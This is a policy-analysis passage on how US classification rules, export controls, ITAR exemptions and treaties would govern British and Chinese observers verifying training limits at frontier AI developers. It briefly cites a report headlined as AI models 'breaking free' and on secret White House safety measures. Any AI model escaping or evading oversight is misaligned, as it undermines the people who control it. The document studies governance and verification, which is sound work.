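The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies Restricted Data automatically, without an official's decision. Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The government does not have to own or produce the data. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home could create Restricted Data without seeing a secret document.

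The courts have never fully settled whether the government can enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

A frontier model could cause the same problem by combining published facts into a design that nobody had published. The developer might then have Restricted Data in its logs without any clearance to hold it. Neither its American engineers nor the foreign observer could lawfully keep reading it, and the company would need to ask the Energy Department what to do. A model that only repeats declassified history would not create this problem, but a person without a clearance may be unable to tell the two kinds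 of output apart.

The Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement for cooperation between governments before the United States can share Restricted Data abroad. Britain has had one for defence purposes since 1958. It is unclear whether that agreement would cover an evaluation of a commercial AI model. Even if it did, the evaluator would need a suitable clearance and the US government would have to approve the disclosure. China has no agreement that would let a Chinese observer see weapon design information.

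As with other dangerous tests, the observer could receive only a score. In this case, government staff with security clearances would have to ask the questions, and the Energy Department would have to agree that the score itself revealed nothing classified.

### A developer with one classified annex

Suppose a developer has a facility clearance for one locked building, the annex, where cleared Americans adapt a model for the Pentagon. The rest of the company trains and sells ordinary models, and nothing outside the annex is classified.

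The British evaluator can test an unreleased model in the main office without a clearance. He may need an export licence for some of the answers, but the annex does not affect that. If he wants to compare his cyber results with the NSA's classified ones, his embassy can request a classified visit. His government might find it quicker to ask the NSA directly, since the two countries' intelligence agencies already share information.

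The Chinese observer stays outside the annex, and Washington is very unlikely to approve a request to enter. How much this matters depends on what he has come to check. The large training run in the last section's example used 50,000 chips for 60 days. If the annex held 2,000 chips of the same type, that run would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. The observer could measure the electricity going into the building to check that it did not hold many more chips than the developer claimed. Arms inspectors have long used similar methods to check a site without seeing its secrets.

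The annex could still hide some important work. Training an existing model to be better at cyberattacks takes much less computing than building a new one, so an electricity meter might not reveal it. If the agreement limited models' abilities as well as their size, the Chinese observer could not check the model inside the annex. China might accept this gap if the annex was small, or ask for a similar exemption at its own data centres.

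The Indian engineer also stays outside the annex, as would a colleague with a green card. Both keep their jobs, because the developer can give them work elsewhere in the company. For most of the developer's staff and visitors, the annex's only effect is that they don't enter it.

### A national project classified throughout

Suppose the US government took over the largest training runs and classified the whole project. The June memorandum does not order this, but a government that believed advanced AI would decide a war might do it. The developer's staff would then be producing information for the government, so officials could classify almost everything, including the number of chips, the electricity use and the date of the next run.

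An observer would then be barred from the records he could probably have read without an export licence. He could not see even a power bill, even if it contained no controlled technology. Many of the project's own researchers would also have to leave. A few might qualify for limited access authorizations, but these do not cover Top Secret work.

The British evaluator could get in only if both governments agreed. They already have the necessary security agreement, so Britain would vouch for him and American officials would decide what to release. They might show him the results of safety tests but withhold the training methods. If Britain contributed chips or researchers to the project, it would be in a stronger position to ask for more access.

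The Chinese observer would be shut out unless the US government declassified the information he needed or disclosed it to China under a new agreement. Declassifying a few figures would be simpler. The government could, for example, publish the total computing used each month, but everyone else would learn the figure too, and the observer would still need to visit the site to verify it. Disclosing the figure only to China would keep it from other countries, but China is the country American officials would most want to keep it from.

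The United States might still admit a Chinese observer if it badly wanted its own observers inside a Chinese project. The decision would be political, and even thorough vetting would not entitle the observer to enter.

### Whether classification is the higher barrier

Classification looks like a higher barrier than export control because nobody may see classified information without the government's permission. By contrast, a developer may show a foreigner unclassified information unless export law requires a licence, and much of it needs none. A company can also apply for an export licence for a Chinese engineer, even if it is unlikely to get one, but the engineer cannot get a clearance at all.

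At today's developers, however, export law probably restricts observers more often than clearance rules do. It can affect a biological test or a conversation about chip design even in an office where nothing is classified. The British evaluator may even find classified work easier in some respects, because his government can vouch for him through an established system, whereas the State Department may need a month or more to authorise a single weapons-related test.

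The strongest argument that classification is the higher barrier is that the US government controls it. If the government decided to break an agreement limiting training, it could also classify the training run that broke it. The Chinese observer would then be unable to see the evidence, and could not easily tell whether officials were hiding a breach or protecting a legitimate military project. Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law, but the observer could not check whether they had obeyed without reading the classified file.

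Hickok makes a similar complaint about the NSA's benchmark. There is a good reason to classify it, which is to stop adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but classification also stops outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Secrecy can cause the same problem without formal classification. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, which an observer could check only if they knew the measures existed.

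Export law gives the government much less opportunity than classification does to hide a breach. BIS could send a developer a letter requiring a licence for its model, but it could not turn an electricity record into controlled technology just because it wanted to keep the record private. The government could classify that record if the work was its own. An agreement on training would therefore need to limit how much computing either country could put into classified sites, and let observers measure those sites from outside. Otherwise either government could evade the agreement by moving the work to a classified site.

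## Which waivers could admit an observer, and how long they would last

An individual export licence suits an observer badly because the developer's application has to describe the technology the observer will see, and part of an observer's job is to look for things that nobody has described to them. The US government can instead waive the licence requirement for a named institution, for nationals of certain countries or for a type of visit. It has done so by letter, by regulation and by treaty. The quicker methods are usually easier to undo.

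A waiver lets a developer legally show the observer controlled technology, but does not require it to. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make a private company admit an observer.

### Adding a name to a letter

The simplest waiver is an amended is-informed letter with a list of names, like the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on 26 June 2026. That letter needed no new regulation. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS said the original order had not required review by other departments. An amendment presumably doesn't either. The exemption came two weeks after the order, but Anthropic and the department spent those weeks negotiating. If they agreed on the names, another such letter could take a day.

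The department could admit the British evaluator under an order like the one in June by adding the UK AI Security Institute to the list. The June exemption covered the employees of each listed institution, so Anthropic would not have had to name him. But Lutnick listed only US institutions. Semafor reported that foreign governments did not know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

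A letter of this kind can only relax a requirement that an earlier letter imposed. It does not affect requirements under the ordinary control list or the ITAR, and there has been nothing for it to amend since Lutnick withdrew the June controls. It would mainly protect the evaluator against future controls, if the department promised to include his institute on the list attached to any future order.

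Without that place he would have little hope of a licence. Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau reviews every application under that section with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a Chinese spy agency, but it would also apply to a British official if BIS again used the section for a worldwide order. Harvard Law Review's essay casts doubt on whether using a model is a release at all. If it isn't, he would not need a waiver, but few developers would risk criminal penalties by relying on that reading.

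### Exceptions for partner countries

A licence exception is a standing permission that BIS writes into the EAR. Any company that meets the conditions can use it immediately without applying. Several exceptions favour partner countries, but Just Security notes that none favours Chinese nationals.

License Exception ACE, in section 740.22, is probably the most useful waiver for the British evaluator's cyber tests. It covers exports, including deemed exports, of listed cyberattack tools and the technology behind them. A developer can generally use it to show a British official how such a tool works. It excludes most releases to Chinese government bodies, and therefore the Chinese observer.

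BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers, created another exception, called IEC. A country qualifies for a given item by adopting export controls equivalent to the American ones, and BIS adds countries to the list of eligible countries as they do so. IEC does not cover AI models, but if BIS put model weights back on the control list, it could use the same method, and Britain could qualify by adopting an equivalent control. The abandoned 2025 control on weights relied on a fixed list of partner countries instead.

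How BIS lists an item also affects which exceptions remain. The published control that Mayer Brown proposed, in the holding category 0Y521, could be worse for foreign evaluators than a letter. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, current to July 2026, companies may use only two kinds of exception for items in this category, those for programmes run by US agencies and any that the government writes for that item. The government decides whether to write one when it lists the item, so Britain would need to ask before then.

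China has far fewer options. For much of the equipment used to make advanced chips, and the technology that goes with it, the July text allows exports to China only under one part of License Exception GOV, the exception for governments.

### The exception for governments and inspectors

License Exception GOV is a collection of permissions for different official bodies. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives its text as of June 2026.

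Under one permission, a company can send most controlled items to an agency of a "cooperating government" for official use in that government's territory. The cooperating governments are those of Singapore, Taiwan and a listed group of partner countries that includes Britain. A developer could therefore send many controlled documents to the institute in London. It is less clear whether the developer could show them to the evaluator in San Francisco, although the law treats that as an export to Britain. The permission excludes cybersecurity items, some encryption and anything that BIS controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so it leaves out much of what a safety tester would want to see.

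An international body counts as a cooperating government only if all its members do. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not. An AI inspectorate that included both the United States and China would not qualify, because China is not a cooperating government.

The permission for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, covers equipment and software that companies send to the agency's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo, but not technology. A company can use it to supply the agency with a surveillance camera, but not to tell an inspector how a controlled machine works.

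The chemical weapons permission comes much closer to what an AI observer would need. It applies to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body in The Hague that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers controlled technology that foreign inspectors learn about at an inspection site by looking at equipment or talking to people, and it lets them later use abroad the knowledge they acquired in the United States. BIS made no exception for Chinese inspectors, so a Chinese chemist on an official team can see controlled technology at an American plant without a licence under the EAR.

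The inspectors may not use the permission to take away samples collected in the United States, and everyone must protect the company's confidential information. Most items that BIS controls for military reasons are available only to close partners. BIS could copy this paragraph for AI inspections with few changes, replacing chemical sites with data centres. It has not done so, and the existing text covers only the chemical weapons inspectorate.

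### Visits that a US agency runs

GOV also covers programmes that the US government runs with foreign governments or international organisations, and this is the most powerful waiver now available. A US agency may itself export any item subject to the EAR to carry out such a programme, if the programme is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". BIS accepts this waiver even for items in the 0Y521 category, and it is the only licence exception that applies despite the military intelligence rule Lutnick cited in June.

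The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could use this permission for a joint test with the British institute. The developer would give the controlled material to the American centre, which it can do without a licence, and the centre's staff would then show it to the evaluator as part of a programme they ran. The agency has to be a real participant, because the permission is not available when an agency merely passes something on for a private company. A Commerce official could not just hand the developer's files to the evaluator.

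A related paragraph lets the developer make the disclosure itself, but sets more conditions:

- the agreement with the foreign government must be in force;
- the head of the responsible US agency, or a delegate, must authorise the disclosure in writing, specifying the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners;
- the developer must have a contract with a US agency to provide the items;
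- BIS must not control the items because of chemical or biological weapons.

The last condition rules out the most sensitive biological answers. This paragraph also does not override the military intelligence rule, so another order like the one in June could stop a visit that relies on this paragraph, but not one run by the agency itself. Even the stronger permission might not be enough, because Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 Act, and an exception to the military intelligence rule may not remove a control based on the Act.

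The Defense and Energy departments have a shorter route. A company may export an item on an official written request or directive from either department. If the Energy Department sponsored a visit, its officials could issue the document the same day. They would still have to obey every other law, including the rules on nuclear information.

For the Chinese observer, the hardest requirement to meet is that the agreement be "authorized by law". BIS has decided that cooperation agreements signed by NASA, the US space agency, meet this requirement, so an agreement need not be a treaty. It is less clear whether an agreement with China that the President signed without Congress's approval would meet it. Congress can also forbid such cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China unless they first satisfy certain conditions.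 A similar ban on the Commerce Department would close this route.

### A general licence

A general licence is a permission that BIS publishes for anyone who meets its terms. BIS used one in September 2024, when it put new controls on quantum computing technology. It would refuse licences to send this technology to China by default, but it let companies in the United States show the technology to people from China and other restricted countries without applying for a licence. BIS explained that more than half of the degrees American universities award in the field go to temporary residents, and that licensing these workers individually would be "devastating" to progress.

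In return, companies must report to BIS every year on each person, giving roughly the information required in a licence application. They must also tell BIS within 30 days if the person stops working for them. If BIS has concerns about someone's access, it can require a licence for that person alone. BIS was stricter about the technology for a new type of transistor used in advanced chips, limiting the general licence to foreign staff and contractors who already had jobs on 6 September 2024, the day the rule took effect.

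BIS could write a general licence for observers in the same way. It might cover anyone the Chinese government sent under a named agreement, but only for the records needed to check a limit on training. The annual reports would be useful here, because the American side would want to know who had visited and what they had seen. The licence could also take effect on the day BIS published it, as the 2024 licence did.

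Such a licence would probably exclude some observers. The 2024 licence does not cover people on the government's restricted-party lists, or cases where the company knows of a prohibited end user. A developer could not rely on a licence with the same terms if it knew that the observer's reports would go to Chinese military intelligence.

### Exemptions from the arms rules

None of these permissions affects the ITAR, which the State Department administers. A developer that expects a test to produce military technical data also needs authorization from that department.

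Britain has a fairly generous exemption. Since September 2024, section 126.7 of the ITAR has let American companies share many defence items and much technical data with approved users in Britain and Australia without a licence. The exemption is part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between the three countries. The developer would have to register with the State Department, and the British institute would have to be an approved user. After that, neither would need to apply before each test. But the exemption excludes a long list of technologies, including controlled information about biological agents.

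For biological tests, the State Department can instead approve a technical assistance agreement, which allows repeated disclosures to named foreign parties over several years. This would suit the evaluator better than applying separately for every model, but, like an individual licence, it would cover only the subjects it described.

The exemptions are almost useless for the Chinese observer. China is on the ITAR's list of countries to which exports are generally prohibited, and nearly all the exemptions exclude those countries. Congress also suspended licences for arms exports to China after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. The President can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, as presidents have done for some satellite launches. A president seems very unlikely to do this to let a Chinese official read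 a model's answers about nerve gas.

### How Congress made room for earlier inspectors

The most demanding option is a treaty with a statute to implement it, because two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to the treaty and both houses must pass the statute. The United States has done this for chemical and nuclear inspections, and in both cases Congress kept substantial ways to refuse them.

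The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 authorises international teams to inspect American sites, including private ones. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant. The President may object to an individual inspector, and may deny a request to inspect any facility if he decides the inspection may threaten national security. Critics have long argued that this power to deny inspections breaks the convention, which does not let a country refuse an inspection that another member has demanded, though no member has yet demanded one.

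The IAEA's inspections in the United States rest on an agreement that came into force in 1980 and on the Additional Protocol, which has given the agency wider access since 2009. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not have to accept inspections, so it could choose its terms. Both documents contain a national security exclusion, which lets the US government keep inspectors away from activities it decides are of direct importance to national security. The 2006 statute that implements the protocol requires American officials to accompany the inspectors. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries on the State Department's list of sponsors of terrorism, which does not include China.

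Both systems use managed access, which lets a host hide secrets without turning inspectors away. Under the chemical convention, for example, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some buildings of their choice. At an AI developer, covering equipment would work if the observer had come to count racks, but logging off the computers would not work if the observer had come to check what the computers were running.

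The closest precedent for a resident observer from a rival state comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. To check that production had stopped, up to 30 Soviet inspectors could stay at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian inspectors took over in Magna and stayed until the treaty's 13-year inspection period ended in 2001.

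The treaty gave the Magna inspectors privileges much like those of diplomats, and neither government could end the arrangement just because it had become inconvenient. The inspectors watched the gates and the perimeter and checked vehicles large enough to carry the forbidden missile parts. They could not move freely through the plant, so they needed to see very little controlled technology. A Chinese observer who counted chips entering and leaving a data centre would also need to see very little.

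The three arrangements took very different lengths of time. Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna about seven months after the two leaders signed the missile treaty. The United States signed the chemical convention in January 1993, and Congress passed the implementing act almost six years later. The nuclear protocol took more than ten years from signature to entry into force. The missile treaty named the Magna plant, which belonged to a defence contractor, whereas the other two agreements affected many private companies. An AI agreement that covered five named developers might take less time than one that covered every large data centre in the country.

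### The shortest route for the British evaluator

The evaluator needs no waiver for most of his visit. He can read safety records, use the model for ordinary tasks and probably see the weights. If a cyber test produces listed technology, the developer can probably rely on License Exception ACE, though it should check that each of the model's answers qualifies.

For biological and other weapons tests, the State Department would have to approve a technical assistance agreement between the developer and the British institute. Without that approval, Americans would have to run all of the evaluator's dangerous tests and give him the scores.

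He would also need protection against another order like the one in June. The simplest protection would be a written promise from the Commerce Department that his institute will be on the list of exempt institutions from the first day. A stronger one would be to make his tests a joint programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff would handle any disclosure that the order affected. The centre would have to agree, which seems realistic because the British institute already works with it.

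### The shortest route for the Chinese observer

The Chinese observer's list is also quite short if he has come only to check a limit on training. Chip counts, running times and electricity records probably need no licence. The developer can keep him away from weapons tests, which he doesn't need to see, so the ITAR would rarely come up. He would need:

- a visa, which the State Department can refuse;
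- the developer's consent, or a statute that requires it to admit him;
- a signed agreement between the two governments that says what he may check;
- cover for controlled technology that he sees or hears by accident, or that he needs in order to check a figure.

The last item is the hardest to get. The quickest method is for a US agency to run the visit under License Exception GOV. American officials would accompany the observer, disclose any controlled technology themselves and check his notes. If some of the notes contained controlled technology that the agreement entitled him to, the agency could itself send those notes to Beijing under the same exception.

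This route depends on the agreement being "authorized by law". A president who urgently wanted observers in China might say his existing powers were enough, and BIS could accept that within days. A developer's lawyers would probably be much more comfortable with an act of Congress. A short act could approve the agreement, name the American agency that runs the visits and declare that disclosures under the agreement need no licence under the EAR.

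A general licence would be the next best choice, because BIS could issue it without Congress and the developer could speak to the observer directly. But it would only solve the export problem, and the developer could still refuse to let the observer in.

### How much warning each permission gives

Axios quotes Lutnick, on the letter of 26 June, as reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements and to change the list at any time. The other instruments vary less in duration than one might expect.

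| Permission | Who can end it | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A name on a letter's list | Commerce Secretary | None |
| Licence exception, including GOV | BIS | None |
| General licence | BIS, for everyone or for one person | None |
| ITAR exemption | State Department | None |
| Treaty like the chemical convention | President | 90 days |
| Treaty like the 1987 missile treaty | President | Six months |
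| Act of Congress | Congress | As long as it takes to pass a new law |

Licence exceptions are less permanent than their place in the published regulations suggests. According to eCFR, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any of them "without notice" to protect national security or foreign policy, and may stop a transaction halfway through. Once a company has been told of a suspension, it can no longer rely on the exception. BIS could revoke even the chemical inspectors' permission this way. The United States would still have its duties under the convention, but a plant manager who talked to an inspector might be breaking American law.

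General licences are no safer. When BIS issued the one for quantum technology, it also asked the public what effect removing the licence would have. Even if a general licence has an end date, BIS can act sooner. On 10 November 2025, it suspended for a year a general licence that was due to expire on 1 December, along with the restriction the licence had eased.

BIS can also change its regulations very fast. It announced its rule on remote access to chips on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, but that delay was BIS's choice. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule.

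### What a rival state could rely on

A treaty gives a foreign government more warning, but it isn't permanent. In February 2019 President Trump gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the 1987 missile treaty, after both he and President Obama had accused Russia of breaking it. He didn't need a vote in Congress. When a group of legislators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do so.

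Congress has tried to slow such decisions. In December 2019 it required the administration to give 120 days' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration began to withdraw the following May without waiting the 120 days.

An act of Congress is harder for a president to undo. If Congress ordered developers to admit Chinese observers and exempted the necessary disclosures from export law, neither BIS nor the Commerce Secretary could reverse this with a letter. But the act would probably contain a national security exception like the one for chemical inspections, and the President could invoke it when access mattered most. China might ask for an act without the exception, but Congress would be unlikely to agree, since it insisted on an exception even for chemical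 inspectors from a neutral international body.

The length of notice before an observer loses access matters because of how long it takes to train a model. Suppose an American developer needs 60 days for a run that breaks the agreed limit. If the observer's access depends on a letter, the US government could revoke it on the first day, and the developer could finish the model before the two governments had scheduled talks. If a treaty required 90 days' notice and kept the observer in place until it expired, he would be there for the whole run. The US government could still lock him out, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, and China would know at once that something was wrong.

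So of these instruments, China could reasonably rely only on a treaty with an implementing statute, and mostly for advance warning that access would end. China could also respond by expelling the American observers from its own data centres. The inspectors in Magna and Votkinsk were in much the same position, since either government could have retaliated within a day if the other had shut out its inspectors.

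The statute should contain the export waiver itself. If Congress approved the inspections but left BIS to write a licence exception for them, the statute would secure the observer's right to enter the building but not his right to be told anything there.

A letter or a licence exception may be good enough for the British evaluator most of the time, and he can have either one years sooner than a treaty. If he loses access for a month, Britain misses a test of one model and can complain to an ally that wants its cooperation on many other things. But the American request that kept new models from his institute in September did not depend on export law, so none of the waivers would have helped him. To prevent another such request, he would need a commitment from the White House not to make one.
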